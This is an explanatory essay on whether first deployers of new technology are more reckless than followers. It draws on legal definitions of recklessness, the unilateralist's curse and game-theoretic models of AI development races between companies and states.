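# Are the First to Deploy a New Technology More Reckless than Those Who Wait?

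## What it means to call a first mover reckless

A first mover is a developer that puts a new kind of technology into real use before its rivals do. A follower deploys something comparable later, by choice or because it was slower. Deployment can mean use by the public or within the developer's own organisation. Many people believe first movers are more careless than followers. They reason that testing and risk analysis take time, so a developer that skips them finishes sooner, and the first to finish probably skipped the most.

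Much of the recent debate about this belief concerns artificial intelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that "[t]hose prepared to throw safety out the window may get to ASI first." ASI (artificial superintelligence) is AI far more capable than any human. They assume that very capable AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. They also cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and only one of these would need to get ahead for the warning to come true.

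The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) makes the milder claim in *AI Governance* that developers who expect large gains from being ahead may "cut corners" and expose the world to risks "that they would otherwise prudently avoid". This claim applies to everyone in the race, whoever wins. Neither company in his two commercial examples was a first mover. Boeing designed the 737 MAX airliner to answer a rival model from Airbus, and Uber was trying to catch up in self-driving cars. Kolt (2024) likewise faults the whole AI industry when he writes that its developers "generally underinvest in safety". In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), an interview by Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who shared this worry and wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening".

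Other writers think being ahead makes it easier to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay ahead in AI partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country with a lead could use some of the extra time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, reply that he assumed the US government would want to do so. Their objection about motives is a good one, but it doesn't refute his point that a lead creates the opportunity. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that in a race with no finishing line, the further a company is ahead of its nearest rival, the less incentive it has to sacrifice safety for speed.

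Part of this disagreement comes from treating the leader and the first mover as the same developer. The leader is whichever developer is ahead at a given moment, and the laggard is whichever is behind. A leader that uses its lead for testing may never become the first mover, because a laggard can deploy an unfinished product first.

### Recklessness, negligence, error and bad luck

Under the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US states' criminal laws, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, given the purpose of the conduct and "the circumstances known to him". A negligent person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it.

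Harm can also come from honest error or bad luck, neither of which involves fault. Suppose a company's new battery catches fire in people's homes. The homeowners' loss is the same whatever led to the fire. The company was reckless if its engineers had seen fires in testing and its managers shipped the battery anyway to beat a rival. It was negligent if nobody ran a test that any competent manufacturer runs. It made an honest error if its engineers ran every known test and the defect appears only after three years of use. It had bad luck if its engineers correctly put the chance of a fire at one in many millions and it reasonably accepted that risk.

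By this standard, a developer that sincerely believes its product is harmless cannot be reckless, however wrong it is, though it may well be negligent. A developer that declines to run a test because it fears the result is easier to call reckless, since it already knows there is a risk worth testing for. The standard is harder to apply to companies because the engineer who knows about the defect and the executive who sets the launch date are often different people.

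The word "unjustifiable" is the hardest to apply. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reproduces the Code drafter's example of a surgeon who performs an operation that he knows will very likely kill the patient, but who reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon takes a substantial risk but is not reckless. First movers can similarly argue that the technology will do great good, or that a less careful rival will deploy it if they do not. They may sometimes be right. But the surgeon's patient may benefit from the risk, whereas a new technology can endanger people who gain nothing from it and never agreed to it. The drafter conceded that no formula determines whether a risk is justifiable and that a jury must decide whether to condemn the conduct. People can therefore agree on all the facts about a launch and still disagree about whether it was reckless.

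### What pulls a developer towards haste

A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain in customers, data, reputation or rights that comes from deploying first. For example, the company with the first good navigation app collects traffic data that improves the app and makes it harder for later apps to compete. Askell and colleagues list patents, trade secrets, customers' difficulty in switching, and early access to scarce hardware and talent among the sources of such gains. They also list advantages for followers, who can use the front-runner's research, know more about the market, and face clearer regulation. They note that companies have less reason to race if the advantages of following outweigh those of being first.

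An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A car with faulty brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as its buyer. To internalise a harm is to bear it, and so to take it into account. A carmaker that has to compensate injured pedestrians has its own reason to fix the brakes.

Some of these incentives favour caution. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous pay less for it or go elsewhere, and a company that expects to stay in business has a reputation to protect. According to Askell and colleagues, these incentives fail when buyers cannot judge safety for themselves, which the researchers expect to be common with complex AI systems. Buyers of any brand-new technology seem likely to have the same problem, since nobody has used it for long enough to know how safe it is.

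### Four explanations for harm by early deployers

If first movers do more harm than followers, there are at least four possible explanations, and only some of them involve recklessness.

One reason a first mover may look reckless is that the developers who see the least danger act first. If ten companies estimate the risk of the same product, their estimates will differ, and the company with the lowest estimate has the least reason to hold back. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which an act that any one of several parties can take alone happens too often because the party that most overrates it decides. The company that goes first may have been conscientious but underestimated the risk. That is morally very different from a developer that sees the danger as clearly as anyone and does not care. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both launch early with few precautions.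 Internal documents might distinguish them, since the optimist's would show a low estimate of the risk and the indifferent developer's would show a high one that somebody overruled.

Competition is another explanation, and it doesn't require the first mover to be unusual. In a race to the bottom, each company lowers its safety effort because the others do or might. Rendall and colleagues also describe this, warning that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive "otherwise responsible actors to cut corners". The first mover is then simply the fastest of several hurried companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can all change the outcome.

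The harm may also fall on others. Even a company with no rivals would spend too little on preventing injuries it never has to pay for. Discussions of racing often blend this problem with competition, but the two call for different remedies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how fast AI developers advance, with separate terms for the pressure to race that comes from the hazard to others, from the contest itself, and from valuing the future less than the present.

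Finally, the first user of anything faces unknown hazards. Care helps only so far when nobody knows how a new material will age or how a new drug will interact with an old one. Dafoe remarks that extreme risks are hard to forecast reliably because they are novel. Other harms are more diffuse. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, he observes that it is hard to fault any one person or group for the urban sprawl, new kinds of warfare and climate change that the combustion engine brought.

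The explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions.

| Why early deployers do harm | Would a follower with the same incentives be as careless? | What if the rivals dropped out? | What if the developer had to pay for all the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They see the least danger | No, because it sees more danger | Little change, since the optimist saw no need for more precautions | Little change, since the optimist expects no bill |
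| Competition hurries everyone | Yes | More care | More care, unless the prize for being early exceeds the bill |
| The harm falls on others | Yes | Little change | Much more care |
| Nobody knows the hazards yet | Neither need be careless, but the follower has fewer accidents | Little change | The same hazards, though more developers would wait for someone else to go first |

The first mover is a worse judge of danger than the developers behind it only in the row about optimism. If competition or externalities explain the early deployment, calling the first mover reckless may be accurate but misleading, because the next company in line would have done the same. Replacing one firm's managers with another's would achieve very little. A developer that sees the danger and does not care would also differ from the followers behind it, but a large enough charge might change its behaviour, while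 it would not change the optimist's.

### Why counting accidents cannot settle it

Comparing accident records is a poor way to judge whether a first mover was more reckless than a follower, partly because the records don't account for how much each product has been used. Suppose two products each cause one serious accident per million hours of use, and people have used the first mover's product for six million hours and the follower's for two million. The records will show about six accidents for the first mover and two for the follower, although the products are equally safe. Dividing accidents by hours of use helps, but the hours still aren't comparable, because unknown hazards come to light in the early ones.

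Followers also learn from those accidents, because they can study the failures, copy the repairs and read the regulations that came afterwards. A follower's clean record is therefore partly due to the first mover, and would have been worse if the two had launched in the opposite order.

Hindsight can also distort judgments of recklessness. After a product fails, a memo that warned of the failure looks decisive, but before the launch it may have been one among twenty others, most of which warned of things that never happened. *The wrong kind of information* (Kuvalekar, 2023) analyses a related problem in court. A judge who sees only verifiable evidence may wrongly conclude that a well-meaning person acted recklessly, when that person also had good reasons that can no longer be documented. The prospect of such mistakes can deter people from actions that would have benefited society.

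Luck can make a reckless developer look careful. If it knowingly takes a one-in-twenty chance of disaster for no good reason, it will still avoid disaster nineteen times out of twenty, and its record will then look as clean as a careful rival's.

Missing cases also distort the comparison. A company that studied a technology, judged it too dangerous and shelved it leaves no product and often no public record. Historians can find only the followers that eventually deployed, so the sample leaves out the most cautious of those who waited. This makes first movers look better than they should, while longer exposure and hindsight make them look worse, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

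What developers did before the outcome was known would be better evidence. Askell and colleagues name precautions that a researcher could check: testing for safety and security during development, studying the likely social effects before release, and willingness to delay a release or abandon a project that falls short. They also ask whether the evidence behind a developer's risk estimate was good enough, so a company can fail their standard even if nothing goes wrong. The choice of product can also be evidence. In the model in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a developer that decides against waiting can still choose between the most capable version it knows how to build and a weaker version it understands better. Choosing the weaker version is a form of care that would not show up in a count of accidents.

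Precautions mean little, however, without a record of what the developer knew. A follower that runs ten tests where the first mover ran four may be more careful, or it may have learned about six hazards from the first mover's accidents. A fair assessment compares each developer's precautions with what a competent developer could have known on the day of the launch. Developers' opinions of themselves and their rivals are weak evidence of this. Dafoe warns that organisations may come to see their own conduct as safer than their rivals', so a company's praise for its own caution and its complaints about a competitor's haste both need outside support. Dated test results, written warnings and records of who overruled them are much stronger evidence. The most informative cases are those in which two developers had the same warning at the same time and only one went ahead.

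## Why the first to act tends to underrate the danger

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) presents a simple model of the unilateralist's curse. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead, so the whole world bears the effects of a decision based on the most optimistic estimate.

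### The model, with numbers

Suppose N agents could each perform some act, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and one agent is enough to make it happen. The act's true value for the common good, V*, is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*. Each agent forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, average zero and have the same spread for every agent.

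Let F be the chance that one agent abstains. Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N abstain is F multiplied by itself N times, or F^N. The chance that at least one agent acts is therefore 1 − F^N. (In the paper's notation this is 1 − F(−V*)^N, where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors.)

Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An agent will go ahead only if it overrates the act by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time, so F is about 0.84. With five agents, F^5 is about 0.42, and the chance that somebody acts is 58%. With ten agents it is 82%. Each agent is as careful as before, but a larger group has more chances for someone to make a large mistake.

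### Error without recklessness

The model doesn't include timing, but it is natural to assume that the agent with the highest estimate acts first. The highest of five independent estimates is above the truth 97% of the time, and on average exceeds it by about 1.2 standard deviations. The first to act has therefore probably underrated the danger more than the others, even though all five used equally good methods. The curse arises without selfishness or habitual optimism. An optimistic bias, like that of people who overrate their own skill and enter a market too readily, would make it worse.

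None of these agents is reckless, since each sincerely believes that the act will do good, but this assumes that all were equally careful. Suppose instead that one of five developers does sloppy research, so that its errors have a standard deviation of 2. If the true value is −1, this developer goes ahead 31% of the time, and each of its rivals 16%, because sloppy estimates are more often far too favourable. A first mover that does harm was therefore not necessarily careless, but carelessness makes a developer more likely to move first and do harm. Such a developer would usually be negligent rather than reckless, since it never learned how large the risk was.

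In the model, the act also needs to happen only once. This fits one of the paper's historical examples, the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one, the grazier Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The model fits cars, drugs and gene-edited babies less well, because each further use adds its own risk and a follower that holds back still prevents some harm.

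### When the assumptions change

Real developers read the same research and often run the same tests, so their errors are probably correlated. If all their errors were identical, a hundred agents would behave like one, and the bad act in the example would go ahead 16% of the time. With a correlation of one half, the chance is 41% for five agents and 54% for ten. Correlation therefore weakens the curse. It also makes the first mover less unusual, since the other developers share much of its error.

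Agreement is weaker evidence when people's errors are correlated. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, imagines a population in which 90% of people take their view on a topic from the same guru. Anyone who acted against the guru's view would appear to be defying an overwhelming majority, but would really be going against one person's judgment.

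Agents can also differ in how much risk they will accept. Suppose four developers act only if they expect a positive result, while a fifth will act on any estimate above −1. The fifth would launch a product that it expected to do moderate net harm, perhaps because the harm falls on others. When the true value is −1, it goes ahead half the time, against 16% for each of the others. The developer most likely to act first is now the one least concerned about the danger, and "reckless" may be the right word for it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes that what benefits a self-interested agent may harm everyone else, and that the agent may also overestimate its own benefit.

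*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a race in which the first mover sees the danger, unlike a first mover under the curse, who underrates it. Two rivals are trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work. A catastrophe would ruin both of them, whichever one caused it, so the harm it would do doesn't affect either rival's decision about when to deploy. They deploy early to avoid losing the prize, even when the expected result is negative.

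When the act is good, it helps that anyone can go ahead. Suppose the true value is +1 and each of five agents has a 16% chance of wrongly holding back. All five will hold back only about once in 10,000 cases. The first mover has probably still overrated the act, but this doesn't matter. As a hopeful example, Rendall and colleagues suggest that if one state learned how to make advanced AI pursue its makers' goals and shared the method, other states would probably adopt it.

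### Voting, deferring and raising the bar

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an agent that wants to serve the common good, and knows that others could perform the same act, should become less willing to act alone. The reduction should be large enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Agents can achieve this by pooling what they know, letting the group or one member decide, or requiring a higher estimate of the act's value before they act.

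Here is how some of these rules perform for five agents under the original assumptions of independent errors and equal accuracy.

| Rule | Chance that a bad act (value −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good act (value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One agent, picked arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All share their estimates and follow the average | 1% | 99% |

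Sharing information works best, but it is often impractical. The agents may not know who the others are, the information itself is sometimes dangerous, and commercial rivals have secrets to protect. Voting does almost as well and leaves everyone free to keep disagreeing, in line with the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced broadly accepted guidelines. Where no vote is possible, an agent can imagine one and act only if it thinks a majority would approve.

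If only those able to perform the act can vote on it, the vote will be biased towards optimists, because some developers will have judged the technology too dangerous years earlier and never acquired the ability to deploy it. Such a vote also gives no say to the people the act would affect. Giving every party a veto would block too many good acts, because the most pessimistic party would decide. Laws can settle who decides within a country, but if each country follows its own law, the country with the most permissive law will act first.

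When several companies bid at auction for something worth the same to all of them, the highest bidder has probably overrated it and will pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. A sensible bidder asks what the item would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, and bids that smaller amount. A developer can raise its bar for launching in the same way, by asking what its product would be worth if every rival had considered the same launch and declined. In the paper's worked case, where good and bad acts are equally common, two agents should each require an estimate of at least 0.54 before acting, and four agents an estimate of at least 1. For four agents facing an act worth −1, the higher bar cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from 50% to 9%.

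*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong post, extends this reasoning. Suppose several scientists are deciding whether to publish a risky paper, and each has a private impression of whether publishing would be good. One scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others follow their impressions, their silence means they all think publishing is a bad idea, so she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons like this, their silence reveals nothing about what they think, so she should trust her own impression. The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time.

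For fifteen scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and who consider the two kinds of mistake equally bad, that share is about 15%. A harmful paper would then appear 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their impressions. But a beneficial paper, which would almost certainly have appeared before, would now fail to appear 18% of the time. Careful reasoning in isolation therefore helps, but asking the others works much better, since a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time for either kind of paper.

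### The case for acting alone

"The Unilateralist's Curse", which proposes the principle of conformity, admits it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed the principle, because much of what now counts as progress began with people whom most of their contemporaries opposed. It discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong to do so. The 2013 version also concedes that, by this principle, Galileo perhaps ought to have obeyed the Church.

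One reply is that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. Another is that earlier societies were too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky, since many separate acts of defiance could amount to one large bet on science that happened to turn out well. If luck explains the record, people should adopt the principle now. But if the curse was making up for too much deference, and people are still too deferential, adopting it would make things worse. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises this second possibility, suggesting that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree.

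The essay on LessWrong goes further and argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone are far larger than the costs. Its examples are weaker than they look. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, is famous for holding back. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman defied Nazis and slaveholders, not well-meaning people who judged the common good differently. Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands, is a better example, since he introduced a new practice whose value others misjudged. The essay is more convincing when it lists the things that already discourage lone actors, such as punishment, loyalty to friends and loss of funding. A commenter objects that acting alone could go well for centuries until a technology arrives with which one mistake is irreversible. That seems right, since a good record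 with recoverable mistakes is little reassurance about a technology like that.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because the later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. He also argues that markets need entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people consider worthless. He makes exceptions for small chances of extreme harm, for badly regulated fields and for new technologies. His example of bad regulation is leaded petrol, because governments in the 1920s were unable to control pollution. He thinks future AI falls under all three exceptions.

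Armstrong's exceptions apply more to first movers than to followers, which usually face clearer rules. His malaria researcher can be optimistic because somebody else will check the drug. A developer that releases a new product straight to the public has no such check, so it should distrust its own favourable estimate more.

### Tests on auctions, games and professionals

Some evidence suggests that people can correct for this sort of error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, who found that firms in US federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. But a company that overbids loses its own money, and it can compare what it paid with what it got. A developer has less reason to learn from mistakes that mainly harm other people.

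Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some were games with members of the public, and others put hypothetical situations to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information, so differences in values could not explain the results. People usually acted too often. Many went ahead when the act looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

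In one game, a group looks for a prize in one of two boxes. It opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B, and each member has a private clue of known reliability. The larger the group, the more reliable a clue should be before anyone insists on box B. In *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation based on the experiment's data, Baldava puts the best threshold at about 75% for three people and 95% for thirty. People hardly allowed for group size. The threshold they used, about 76% when the prize was one cent, rises by less than one percentage point over the same range.

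However, Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to act even when acting looked worthwhile. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* offers an explanation. In its experiments, people felt less confident when they decided for others, although their decisions were no less accurate. In Lewis and colleagues' experiments, this reluctance to act reduced the excess of action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A race between a handful of developers of a dangerous technology would meet both conditions, so the curse may be weaker there than the formula implies. But a large company might lose some of this protection by dividing responsibility among so many people that nobody feels responsible.

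None of these experiments involved a real launch. Writers often point to the research team that synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. Lewis and colleagues use it as an illustration, and *Unilateralist's curse*, an online reference entry, lists a 2018 article in which Gregory Lewis asks whether it was a case of the curse. Other teams might have refrained because of the danger, or they might have lacked interest or money. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how each team that could have done the work judged the risk before anyone published.

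## Whether the leader or the follower cuts safety in models of a race

Under the unilateralist's curse, the first to act has misjudged the danger. Economists and political scientists have modelled races between developers who know how dangerous their technology is and accept some of the danger to win. Developers in these models choose low safety deliberately, so the models bear more directly than the curse on whether first movers are reckless.

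*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a winner that chose 0.4 has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of causing a disaster that hits everyone.

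The teams in the model can respond to each other, and that affects which of them is careless. If two equally capable teams instead had fixed safety levels of 0.9 and 0.5, the less careful team would win under this scoring rule, so the first mover would be the careless one.

### The lead divided by the enmity

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

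Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's lead over the runner-up, and s the leader's safety. To overtake, the runner-up must make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning that way is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

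The leader chooses the most safety it can have without being overtaken, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This matches the paper's result.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up could win only by cutting its safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. It would get the same payoff by letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader tried a safety of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety of nearly 0.4 and would prefer that payoff, also nearly 0.4, to the 0.3 from letting the leader win. A lead of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe, while a lead of 0.05 would allow a safety of only 0.1. This agrees with Askell and colleagues' view that a long lead favours safety.

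Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, derive the same formula as a special case of a broader model. They also calculate the runner-up's safety as (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.2 in the example. The runner-up is less careful than the leader, but it loses, so its AI never puts anyone at risk. It does harm indirectly, by forcing the leader to lower its safety to 0.4. The calculation uses only the runner-up's enmity, so a leader with no enmity toward its rival would be just as unsafe.

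### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually raises the danger because it narrows the gap between the best two. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random from some range, the average gap between the top two is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the danger. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know every team's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know none, including their own. The table applies their formulas to bitter rivals (an enmity of 1) with capabilities between 0 and 2, so skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

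| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has to choose a level of safety that suits an average race. If there are only two teams, cutting safety a little is too unlikely to change the result to justify the extra danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones have more reason to risk cutting safety. When teams know everyone's capability, those that find they are nearly level cut safety the most.

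More teams generally mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. In that case weak teams take the risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

In this version of the race, a team's safety level rises in proportion to its capability, up to a maximum of 1. Two bitter rivals with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8 choose safety levels of 0.6 and 0.4. The stronger team still wins, 0.6 to 0.4, so the first mover is the more careful team.

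Emery and colleagues object that the model gives victory to whichever team has the slightest edge, whereas real races also depend on luck. They add a random element and find that if luck matters enough, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. The published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), finds that rivals who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart and more if they are close.

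The laggard also sometimes wins by luck, and its lower safety then matters. The danger grows further if a losing team's AI can do harm too, because laggards cut more corners than leaders and each team is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

### When everyone matches the least careful

All the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have the same attitude to winning, but in Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, attitudes can differ. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, for example by limiting what an AI may do on its own. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning a prize. But past some threshold, which the players don't know, the technology causes a catastrophe for all of them. The chance of crossing that threshold depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

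Polborn proves that all players choose the same level of restrictions in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each player settles on one level and none could do better by changing its level alone. If one company is stricter than its rival, the extra strictness doesn't reduce the risk, which the rival's looser technology already determines, but does lower the company's chance of winning. The company therefore loosens its restrictions to match its rival's.

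Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, was warned that the bomb might ignite the oceans. He wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In the model, someone who held that view without exception would gain nothing by cutting safety. But a player who valued winning even slightly would cut safety as much as the least careful rival.

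The company most eager to win determines which safety levels are stable, because it has the most to gain by cutting safety below the others' level. Replacing that company could make all of them safer. But an inspector would find identical safeguards at every company, couldn't tell which one had led the others to lower theirs, and might conclude that replacing any one company would make no difference.

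In Polborn's numerical example, the keenest player values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. If a player who is 10% looser on safety than a single rival wins 57% of the time, the best equilibrium carries a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two players and 4.5% with five. If that player wins 95% of the time, the chances rise to 42% and 32%. Players who fear catastrophe far more than they want to win can therefore still take large risks if a small advantage nearly always wins.

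A race between two players is the worst case here, provided that neither values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With more players, relaxing safety slightly is less likely to turn a loser into the winner, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each player, however many others it kills.

The result that everyone chooses the same restrictions depends on the assumption that loosening them costs nothing. Polborn notes that if a more powerful technology also costs more to develop, players who care much less about winning may remain more careful than the rest. He also notes that maximum looseness is always one possible equilibrium when everyone chooses at once, but that players who move one after another can avoid it if a safer equilibrium exists. To reach that safer equilibrium, someone has to be willing to go first with tight restrictions.

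### The laggard that gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states racing for a military or political advantage. As described earlier, each state can deploy the most capable version, deploy a weaker but better-understood one, or wait. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time, so the laggard may catch up. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

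In one numerical case, a state that deploys the technology at the limit of its knowledge has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a state that deploys one level below its limit has a 1% chance. If the laggard's limit is one level below the leader's, the same version of the technology therefore carries a 1% risk when the leader deploys it and an 11% risk when the laggard does.

A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows when the gamble is worthwhile. Suppose that the laggard is sure to be defeated if it waits, and that it counts a disaster as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss equal to its enmity, e. If it deploys now, it has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of being defeated anyway. With an enmity of 0.6, its expected loss is 0.6 if it waits and 0.11 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.53 if it deploys, so it deploys. With an enmity of 0.3, the expected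 losses are 0.30 and 0.32, so it waits.

In the full model, the laggard has more reason to wait because it may catch up. It still gambles if it is hostile enough and its inferior technology is effective enough. The researchers prove this for cases in which deploying at the limit of one's knowledge is moderately risky, the better-understood version is nearly safe, and knowledge grows either very slowly or very quickly. Their calculations suggest the pattern holds more widely.

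A laggard is most dangerous when it is losing but still has a chance, because it would give up if it were hopelessly far behind, and could deploy something equally powerful more safely if it caught up. But when hostility is only moderate, a laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up, and the race is more dangerous when the two are level.

A follower that takes risks with safety can also make the leader hurry, because the leader may want to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. First movers usually defend themselves by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise deploy. In this case they can be right, though outsiders could hardly check what the follower would have done.

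Safety research can backfire in this model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back from deploying their most powerful versions if the risk of doing so is above about 20%. If the risk is below about 17%, both states always deploy them. Research that reduced the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

### The leader that pauses

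Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when a leader would slow down for its own benefit. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance while knowledge about safety improves at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

In the economists' "pacing equilibrium," the follower races at full speed. If the leader isn't too far beyond what is safe, it eventually pauses to let safety research and the follower catch up. The two companies then advance together at the speed of safety research. During the pause, the follower adds no danger by racing because it is still behind, even though it looks like the reckless one.

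Whether the leader will pause depends on what it expects the follower to do next. In one example, if the follower will keep racing after catching up, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races. If it expected the follower to slow down too, it would pause, even with the same values and the same information about the danger.

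When the shared risk in this model is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the economists mainly study, in which each company responds only to the current state of the race. When the risk is moderate, racing and pacing are both possible, and when it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader already far ahead of safety research may also keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

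### How much danger competition adds

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with no rivals would be completely safe, so all the danger comes from competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain market size, companies race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so the company may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

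Polborn's earlier model suggested that additional rivals make the race safer. In that model, players could loosen their restrictions without spending anything, and having more rivals reduced their incentive to do so. In the newer model, players must divide money, staff and computing power between safety and speed. Real AI companies face both situations, since they can drop a restriction without spending anything but have to pay for safety research. Neither model settles whether adding a rival would make the AI industry safer.

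In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tries to quantify the effect of competition. In the model, three companies pass through a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Reaching the end of this period earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stood to gain.

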